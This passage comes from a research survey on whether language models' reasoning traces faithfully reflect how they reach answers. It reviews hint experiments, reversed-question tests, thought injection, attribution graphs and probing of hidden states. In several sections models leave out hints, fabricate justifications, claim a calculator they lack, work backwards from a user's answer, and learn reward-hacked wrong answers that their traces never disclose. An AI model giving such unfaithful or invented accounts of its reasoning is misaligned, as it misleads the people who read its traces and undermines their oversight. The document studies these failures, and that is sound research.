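A model can rely on its trace and still omit from it something that influenced the answer, or include a reason that had no influence. Researchers seldom know all the causes of an answer, so they can't check a trace against a complete list. Many therefore add a cause themselves and check whether the trace mentions it.

### Adding a hint to the question

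Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They wrote sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as making option A the correct answer to every worked example. The feature changed the models' answers, but the traces almost never mentioned it. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist takes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone shapes the answer.

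Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses D.
2. The researchers ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a line of metadata that lists C as the answer.
3. They keep the cases where the hint changed the answer.
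4. They count how many of those traces mention the hint.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were messages saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, and Claude mentioned these in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

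Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting that if the model relied more on its trace, it would mention more of what influenced it. The share of influences it mentioned rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one collection of questions and 20% on another. In a further test, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Its traces often argued that the wrong option was right, which is worse than an omission because the reader gets a bad argument in place of the cause.

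Some of the switched answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. The evaluation group METR checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hints. Claude got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a correct hint, these switches could have been attributed to it, and the traces would have counted as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Anthropic corrected for random guessing, but as METR points out, the correction assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. A model that has ruled out two of four options will guess correctly more often than that.

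These rates are for models released in early 2025, and comparable figures for the newest models are hard to get. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as models stop being misled by hints. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their argument may be too pessimistic, since Mirtaheri and Belkin's 2026 study, described earlier, still found that hints changed some answers in three models. But where a provider releases only a summary of the trace, the summary may leave out the trace's mention of the hint.

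### Asking the same question in reverse

A hint is an artificial cause, so the omissions might result from the test's design. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated causes of models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times.

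One pair of questions is about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but the model can't have applied the same rule in both.

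Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And that lean had to be towards the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

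The lowest figures are uncertain. With a short budget, Claude declined to answer at least once in ten tries on 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger budget, that fell to 6.5%, and slightly more pairs met the conditions. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous after filtering, which is higher than the entire rate for several models.

A model might also recall different facts when the wording changes, and reason honestly from each set. In many of the unfaithful pairs, the traces cited different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But for the median model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in 18% of the unfaithful pairs, so differences in recall can't explain those cases. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their measure as behavioural. It can show that no single stable rule produced both answers, but not what produced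 them.

They found another flaw in solutions that reached the right answer to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. One problem asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) to find every exponent n for which an equation has solutions in positive integers. The model tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote "After careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The conclusion is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

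### Inserting a reason into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the cause in the trace rather than in the question, where the hint experiment puts it. They call this method Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which models nearly always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the model's trace with a sentence telling it to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

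The extreme version of the sentence gave hatred of humans as the reason for avoiding Einstein, and the plausible version said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Three models answered each request 100 times with each version and 100 times without an insertion, for a total of 45,000 samples. After each altered run, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

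| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows are strong evidence for the influence claim, at least for text like this. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the reasons, because each insertion contains both a reason and an instruction to leave the item out. In the Qwen models, two very different reasons had almost the same effect, so the instruction may have caused most of it.

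The disclosure rates describe a later explanation rather than the trace. In this experiment the researchers put the cause in the trace, and the models left it out when they explained their answers, writing instead, for example, that they had wanted a diversity of fields. These explanations are closer to the answers of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who were asked for their reasons afterwards, than to thinking aloud.

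R1's disclosure rates may also be too low, because Hao and colleagues report follow-up replies for all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the item was still in the list. In those runs, the follow-up question makes no sense and there is nothing to disclose. If all of R1's disclosures for plausible reasons came from runs where it omitted the item, its rate in those runs would be about 63% instead of 35.3%. Under the same assumption, its rate for extreme reasons would still be only 7%.

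Hao and colleagues link the invented explanations to sycophancy because Qwen3-8B's hidden states during these replies correlated with a direction for that trait. This doesn't show that sycophancy caused the omissions, because 0.56 is the highest correlation across the 50 requests and the main analysis doesn't compare these replies with truthful explanations. Invented support is also common in other settings, including the steering experiments described earlier. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports it in six reasoning models after researchers altered what the models' hidden states represented about the request.

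### Comparing the stated method with the internal one

All these experiments infer the cause from changes in behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace the computation itself in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released before its first reasoning model.

Their main tool is the attribution graph, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. The researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates part of the original with units that are easier to interpret. These units, called features, each tend to respond to a recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For one prompt and one output token, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly they contributed to each other and to the output. The researchers then remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

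A graph covers only part of the computation. The replacement model imitates the small network in each layer but not attention, so the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one part of the text rather than another. Whatever the features don't reproduce goes into "error nodes", which can't be interpreted. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warn that their published examples are a biased sample of the successes. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing features in the original model.

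In one example, the researchers asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. The graph shows two main paths in parallel. One produces a rough estimate of about 92, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph contains no sign of this method, which is the one taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate way.

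The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't show that written calculations never reflect how a model computes an answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used those digits to compute the answer.

Three other examples do involve text written before the answer:

- **A real calculation.** The model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it got there by computing the square root of 64.
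- **A guess.** The model had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph shows no calculation, although the researchers can't rule out one that their method misses.
- **Working backwards.** The model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the suggested 4 by 5.

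The researchers tested the last case in two ways. When they suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a trace that ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, a false suggestion did not change the final answer. These two tests are the best evidence in this section that a stated calculation did not take place, because they show what the model did instead. But they covered only a few prompts, which the researchers chose with a clear idea of what they would find.

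### What an unmentioned hint proves

Several researchers accept the results of the hint experiments but not the conclusion that the traces are unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a trace can leave out a hint and still be part of how the hint worked. The evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that bypasses it. In a standard version, Y(h, t) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, where h is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the trace. If the model writes trace T₁ with the hint and T₀ without it, then

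total effect = Y(1, T₁) − Y(0, T₀)

effect through the trace = Y(0, T₁) − Y(0, T₀).

Researchers measure the second quantity by removing the hint from the prompt but keeping the trace the model wrote when the hint was there. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint, 0.80 with the hint and its trace, and 0.60 with that trace alone. The total effect is 0.70, and 0.50 of it passes through the trace. In this case, the hint worked mostly by changing which arguments the model wrote down, and those arguments led to the answer.

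The study found that unmentioned hints can act through the trace in this way, and it concludes that a missing mention alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness. That seems right, but whether such a trace counts as faithful depends on the definition. The trace may correctly give the arguments that produced the answer but leave out why the model produced those arguments rather than others. It would then still fail the stricter definition that Barez and colleagues use, which requires a trace to include all the relevant causes. The argument also doesn't apply to false statements, such as the claim to have used a calculator.

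Training may not give models much reason to mention a hint. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a trace mentions anything at all, not only what pressures keep information out. Rewards for correct answers favour text that helps the model find them, and repeating a hint, such as that a professor prefers option A, doesn't help a model that has already read it.

METR argues that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so the trace need not mention it. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some stating the answer and others requiring calculation. It combined them with maths problems that the models couldn't solve unaided. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. In 21,272 runs where the models needed a trace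 to work out the clue, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness, which requires a trace either to contain every major step or to acknowledge the clue. In one METR example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". If the model multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 in its trace, but says the idea came from a dream, the trace still counts as faithful. Under the strict standard, which requires acknowledging the clue, models were unreliable even when the clues were hard. METR's evidence therefore gives more support for trusting a trace about the steps of a difficult calculation than about where an idea came from. METR also had to instruct the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and this may have made them mention the clues more often.

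### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that needs no hints. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is

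NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the explanation provides. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the models' reasoning traces instead of explanations written for a user.

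Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would do by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more predictive in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. So explanations seem to contain some information specific to the model, but most of their predictive value remains when they come from another model that gave the same answer.

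In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

An explanation can also predict a model's answers without correctly describing how the model computes them. Claude's description of carrying the 1 would let a reader predict its answers to other simple sums almost perfectly, but the graph doesn't show that method. This test is therefore better for finding which factors matter to a model than for checking whether the stated steps took place.

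### What a coder can and can't label

Coders can label only the causes that a trace mentions. In the switched answers that Anthropic studied, counting references to hints would have missed about three-quarters of the cases for Claude and more than half for R1. Such counts are lower bounds on how often something influenced a model, and the size of the undercount can differ a lot between models and types of hint.

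As in the first section's invented multiplication example, the same label can cover different computations in real traces. "Computing" would apply equally to the square root that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated and to the cosine that it worked out backwards from the user's answer. "Checking" could apply to the "careful examination" in the Putnam solution, although the trace contains only one failed example. A coder who compares the claim with the steps on the page can catch the problem in the Putnam solution, but not the backwards work on the cosine.

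Despite these problems, many researchers present chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought in their models or datasets do this (244 of the 1,000 they sampled).

A trace can still contain signs of a cause it never names. METR gave OpenAI's o3 a maths problem and another model's trace, without showing it the prompt or any clue, and asked whether that model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. But the runs with a clue all came from problems the models couldn't solve, while the runs without one came from problems they could sometimes solve, so o3 may partly have picked up signs of a failed attempt.

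Coders can also learn more by comparing traces. For example, the switch of argument about the salt flat is visible only when the two traces are read side by side. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to sort such pairs by whether the facts or the argument had changed, but they report only moderate agreement on these finer categories and advise against using them as a formal taxonomy.

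## Do labelled steps correspond to distinct states inside the model?

The text of a trace can't show whether a step labelled "checking" involved a check, so researchers have also used probes to predict step labels from models' hidden states. This tests the representation claim, that hidden states differ systematically between types of step. The probes described earlier instead predict a model's final answer.

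### A probe for eight kinds of step

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on the mathematician George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*, which divides problem solving into four stages. The main analysis covers eight operations from these stages that were common in traces on maths and theorem problems.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Extraction (picking out given information), direct mapping (turning words into a formula) |
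| Planning | Decomposition (splitting the problem into parts) |
| Carrying out the plan | Recall of a formula or rule, deduction, algebraic manipulation, arithmetic computation |
| Looking back | Final answer |

The full scheme also has labels such as error detection and strategy validation, but they are not among the eight. The main results therefore don't cover checking or backtracking, where the text could differ most from what the model is computing.

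GPT-5 divided traces with correct answers into spans and labelled each span. To test the labels, seven people coded a sample of 84 spans, with three people per span. At least two of the three agreed on 81 spans, and GPT-5 chose the majority label for 64 of the 84 (kappa 0.715). The coders did not have to mark where a span began or ended, so nobody checked the boundaries.

The probe works as follows:

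1. For each span, the researchers record the hidden states at one layer and average them over the span's tokens. In some tests they use only the middle token.
2. They compress each average to the 128 directions along which the data vary most, and then to seven numbers chosen to separate the eight labels. Call the result z.
3. For each operation, they find a direction d as in the yes-or-no probes, by subtracting the average z of all other training spans from the average for spans with that label. They then scale d to length 1.
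4. They score each new span by z · d and average the resulting AUC over the eight operations.

They compared the probe with two classifiers that had no access to hidden states. One used only the words in the span and ignored their order. The other used only the span's position, meaning which of 50 equal parts of the trace it occupied.

| Model | Hidden states | Words alone | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
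| Qwen3-8B | 0.937 | 0.849 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 0.708 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.899 | 0.802 | 0.751 |

The hidden states did best in all three models, though only narrowly in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B's result was almost the same without the compression to seven numbers (0.938), so the compression didn't create the separation. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B's original traces also worked on its traces for two other question sets.

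GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text, and the model computes its hidden states from the text, so the hidden states can't contain information about a label that the text lacks. The difference between 0.849 for words and 0.937 for hidden states reflects what a list of words leaves out, such as word order and the preceding sentences. A classifier that read the whole trace in order, as GPT-5 did, might do far better than 0.849. The result still shows that label information is easy to read from the hidden states, which wasn't guaranteed.

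### Controls for wording, context and mistakes

Jeong and colleagues ran several tests of whether the probe just picks up typical words. In one, they compared a span with two others, one with similar words but a different label and one with different words but the same label. If the probe followed wording, the span with similar words should get the closer score. The span with the same label was typically closer for all eight operations, but for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic, the effect was too uncertain to rule out chance.

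The probe still did well on spans that contained words typical of a different operation, with an AUC of 0.919 in Qwen3-8B. But these spans may also contain words typical of their own operation, which the test doesn't remove. Another test used only spans in which digits and mathematical symbols made up 50% to 75% of the tokens. The average AUC was 0.917, but there were only 49 of these spans, and arithmetic was the hardest operation to identify (0.816).

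Jeong and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing common words, such as "is", "so" and "the", that appeared in spans of two different operations. The hidden states for these words were mostly mixed together in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, but in the middle layers they separated according to the operation of the surrounding span. A probe that responded only to the current word's identity couldn't produce this pattern.

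The attention-masking test examined where the signal at the start of a span comes from. The researchers reran the model on the same text but prevented the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The score for the span's label fell on average, with significant drops for five of the eight operations. This makes sense because a first word like "So" can begin many kinds of step, and the model needs context to predict what follows. The test is causal evidence that earlier text shapes the hidden state, but not that the hidden state makes the model carry out the operation.

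To test whether any labelled text would give similar results, Jeong and colleagues coded passages of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as questions, responses, assertions, speculation or information. A probe for these labels reached an AUC of only 0.665 at its best layer, and masking the context didn't lower its average score. They conclude that reasoning operations have a stronger and more consistent organisation. But the comparison is loose, because the novel's labels may be harder to apply and the model didn't write the text. A better control would use non-reasoning text written by the model, with labels that are no harder to apply than the reasoning labels.

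The probe also recognised operations that the model had carried out wrongly. The researchers used GPT-5 to find spans with factual errors, such as bad arithmetic or a misapplied theorem, in Qwen3-8B traces that ended in a wrong answer. A probe trained only on correct traces had an AUC of 0.955 on these spans and 0.971 on error-free spans with the same labels. Errors made deduction and arithmetic steps clearly harder to identify, but made little difference for recall steps.

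This result doesn't count against the process claim, because an incorrect calculation can still be a calculation. But it shows that the probe's output doesn't indicate whether the step worked. It is also compatible with the probe detecting arithmetic sentences regardless of how the model produced the numbers in them.

Jeong and colleagues describe their labels cautiously, as "approximate labels of textually expressed reasoning functions". In their conclusion, they make a bolder claim of "faithful representational correspondence" between the text and the model's internal geometry. The correspondence they found is between hidden states and labels that GPT-5 derived from the text, so "faithful" can't mean here that the trace correctly describes how the model reached its answer.

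### Steering a model towards backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, tried to change how often each kind of step occurred by steering the model. They gave 500 tasks, ranging from maths to lateral thinking, to models trained to imitate R1. GPT-4o labelled the traces with six behaviours, and they steered four of these: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge.

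They built each vector in the usual way, by subtracting the average hidden state over all traces from the average in passages with the label. The labelled passages included the token just before each one began, because the model may switch to the behaviour there. They then scaled each vector to the length of the model's average hidden state. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector there would change the next-token probabilities. They ignored early layers where the vectors closely resembled the representations of individual words.

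In three models working on 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens in passages labelled "backtracking", and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing had similar effects.

But the researchers built the vectors from GPT-4o's labels and then measured success by the share of text that received those same labels from GPT-4o. If a vector only makes phrases like "Wait, perhaps" more likely, GPT-4o will label more of the text as backtracking, and the steering will count as a success. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these directions influence the text, but it doesn't test whether the model reconsiders anything when it writes the additional passages. The length of the vectors is also a concern, because strong steering can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, as Shih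 and colleagues found in other tasks.

The labels are also uncertain. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours or found ones that weren't there. Their appendix prints R1's answer to a riddle about a map, followed by a version with GPT-4o's labels. The labelled version includes several sentences missing from the first, such as a remark about a dry riverbed. Either GPT-4o rewrote parts of the trace or the two versions come from different runs.

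The steering vectors for backtracking and uncertainty pointed in moderately similar directions, while most other pairs were less alike. This could mean that the model represents doubt and a change of approach in related ways, or only that the two labels often apply to neighbouring sentences. The researchers averaged over up to ten tokens of each passage, which may have made the vectors for neighbouring sentences more similar.

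### Grouping steps before naming them

All these vectors depend on a list of labels that researchers chose in advance. Researchers could instead group steps by their hidden states and name the groups afterwards. If the groups match labels that people derived from the text, the labels are less likely to be arbitrary.

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a limited number of parts. It represents the hidden state h as

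h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... + zₙwₙ.

Here b is a constant vector, each w is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current hidden state. Training keeps most z values at zero, so each hidden state uses only a few directions. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature, as in the attribution graphs described earlier. Training doesn't guarantee that a feature stands for something recognisable, so researchers have to check what it responds to.

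In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained very small autoencoders on the hidden states of nine reasoning models, averaged over each sentence. The autoencoders had 5 to 50 features instead of the usual thousands, and only three could be active per sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini then named each feature after reading sentences that activated it. A rough comparison with the labels that Li, Fan and colleagues adapted from Schoenfeld shows where the features match the text-based schemes.

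| Group based on hidden states | Closest Schoenfeld label |
|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Read |
| Step-by-step planning | Plan |
| Arithmetic computation | Implement |
| Meta-cognitive check-ins | Monitor |
| Answer declarations | Answer |
| Legal findings and conclusions | None |

The match is best for routine steps such as calculating and stating the answer. The smallest model also had separate groups for arithmetic, algebraic manipulation and stating known equations, a division closer to Jeong and colleagues' than to Schoenfeld's single Implement label. The legal group reflects a subject rather than a type of step, and probably arose because the questions covered many fields, including law.

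Some of the agreement may come from the naming. Venhoff and colleagues asked o4-mini to identify the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences in each group, so it was likely to propose names that sound like mental operations. As a check, a person named 15 groups from one model without seeing o4-mini's names. Eight names matched, six matched in part and one did not match. Where the names differed, the person tended to describe the content, calling one group "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini chose "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers think o4-mini identified the underlying mechanism better, but the person's names could also mean that the groups partly reflect subject matter.

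They also trained the autoencoder for one model five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of the features in one run had a match in another, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.7. But they also report that the directions within a single autoencoder were often almost parallel, with cosine similarities near 1. If so, unrelated features from two runs could easily count as a match, and the 93.3% figure is weak evidence that the groups are stable.

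Another experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the groups' names. The researchers ran each reasoning model alongside the base model it was trained from. When the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers identified the most active group in the reasoning model and steered the base model with a vector for that group. For reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on average. For models trained to imitate another model's traces, it closed about 11%. In two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, choosing the group at random reduced the figure from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

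The groups therefore contain useful information about how to continue a solution. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that the base model already has. But they trained each vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. A vector could do this by prompting suitable wording, such as the start of an equation, and leaving the base model to work out the rest. They also accept that the low figure for imitation may reflect a weakness in how they found the vectors.

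### Reflection and backtracking in the hidden states

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on the steps that set reasoning models apart. They took traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates R1 and recorded the model's hidden state at the line break after each step. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on these states, without using any labels. GPT-5 then classified the steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and the researchers identified the features most active for each class.

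The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped but were clearly separate from the rest. This supports a broad distinction between reconsidering and moving forward more than it supports the finer distinctions in text-based schemes, such as between checking a result and trying another method. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty in the 2025 steering study were also similar.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the features specific to reflection into one direction w, with length 1, and removed it from the hidden state h:

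h′ = h − w(w · h).

The term w · h measures how far h extends along w, so the subtraction removes exactly that part. The researchers could also strengthen it. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, the model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps without intervention. The average fell to 58.6 with the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 with the strongest amplification. In a simpler problem about polar coordinates, the number of reflection steps went from two to four to six, and the answer was the same each time.

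These interventions acted on the model's final layer, whose output is used only to predict the next token, so they can work only by changing which token comes next. After a line break, they can make "Wait" more or less likely, and the model then continues from whatever it has written. Starting a sentence with "Wait" may well lead to a real check, but the experiment doesn't show that the direction itself is involved in checking.

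The method also depends on labels more than the description "unsupervised" suggests, because the researchers found the features without labels but used GPT-5's labels to decide which ones represented reflection. In a separate experiment, they selected features that made the model more confident about its next token. Steering with those features reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The most frequent words at the start of steps also shifted from "Wait" and "Alternatively" towards numbers and other mathematical text. So a direction chosen for a different property can have the same effect on labelled steps as one named after reflection.

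### Which experts a model uses for each label

Some models divide each layer into many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) tested whether these scores reveal the type of step. They mainly used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

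GPT-5.5 labelled 78,955 short segments as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. Wang and colleagues report no human check of these labels. They measured how well probes predicted the labels using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages a score for each label that is lowered by both false alarms and misses. A probe on the router's scores for a single token, at one layer, reached 0.608, and the best probe on ordinary hidden states reached 0.658. Always choosing the most common label would have given 0.096.

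Several probes classified whole segments using the same neighbouring context. The router probe scored 0.709, compared with 0.566 for a word-based classifier and 0.124 for position. Opening words such as "Wait" didn't explain the result. In segments of at least six tokens, the score was 0.693 with all tokens, 0.677 without the first five and 0.626 with only the first five. The experts associated with a label on one collection of questions also helped identify that label on others. This worked well for reflection but only modestly for execution.

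This agrees with Jeong and colleagues' finding that models process labelled types of text differently. But when the researchers blocked the experts associated with each label, the effects didn't match the names. If the "reflection" experts carried out checks, blocking them should have reduced checking. On 100 competition maths problems, blocking them made traces 5% longer, and the model re-checked its answers about as often. Blocking 200 "planning" experts made traces 22% shorter and reduced re-checking.

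They explain this by noting that each new round of checking usually begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again". They tested the explanation on a related model, Qwen3.6, by going back to 314 points after it had given a first answer and generating the next part of the trace with and without the planning experts. With the experts active, the next plan opened a new line of work 23 times and wrapped up 23 times. With the experts blocked, the model still wrote plans, but most were plans to finish. The next plan opened a new line of work 11 times and wrapped up 68 times.

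The label "planning" thus correctly describes the text these experts are associated with, but not what the model loses when they are blocked. Blocking the "reflection" experts produced no change, but this doesn't prove that they do no checking, because other experts might take over when some are blocked. Wang and colleagues say that the associations alone don't establish what an expert controls.

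### Features that respond to a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to this line of work in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They suspected that many supposed reasoning features respond only to words that are common in traces, and they first gave a mathematical reason to expect this.

Training an autoencoder balances two aims. It has to rebuild the hidden state h accurately, and it has to keep the strengths z small. With a fixed set of directions w at right angles to each other, it minimises

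|h − Σ zᵢwᵢ|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the error, and λ sets the penalty for using features. To minimize the total, the autoencoder measures how far h extends along each direction, subtracts λ/2, and sets any negative result to zero. This keeps one large component but removes many small ones, even if together they are just as important.

Ma and colleagues apply this to a hidden state with two parts. One part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along a single direction. The other is everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning, spread over many directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cue has size 1 and the other part has a typical total size of 1 spread over 100 directions, so its typical size in each direction is 0.1. If λ = 0.6, the autoencoder subtracts 0.3 from each component, which leaves the cue with a size of 0.7 but reduces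 nearly all the other components to zero. According to the formula in the paper, less than 0.3% of their combined squared size remains on average.

This simplified model treats reasoning as random variation around a cue, so it can't show that real features behave this way. The researchers therefore tested autoencoder features from six models. For each combination of model, layer and collection of traces, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. Earlier studies had used similar comparisons to identify reasoning features.

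In the token-injection test, a few of the words that activated each feature most strongly were inserted into web text. Some versions added three words at the start, scattered them through the passage or used them to replace other words. Others inserted short phrases. The change was measured with Cohen's d, the difference between the feature's average activity with and without the inserted words, divided by the standard deviation. The table shows results for the two Gemma 3 models at the same layer, using the same collection of maths traces.

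| Largest effect of inserting words | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 23 | 63 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6 | 9 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 16 | 18 |
| Negligible or not significant | 55 | 10 |

Inserted words increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on which of the 22 combinations was tested, including small effects. At a d of 0.2, activity with and without the inserted words overlaps almost completely, so it's a stretch to say that the words trigger such a feature. The researchers also classified each feature by its largest effect across all insertion methods, which makes it easier to find some effect. Even so, inserted words had a large effect on more than half of the features in the 4B model.

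The features that passed this test then went through a harder one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be responding to, then tried to show that the feature wasn't responding to reasoning. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. A paraphrase counted if it kept the reasoning but reduced the feature's activity to less than a twentieth of its previous maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. The researchers tested 248 features this way, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

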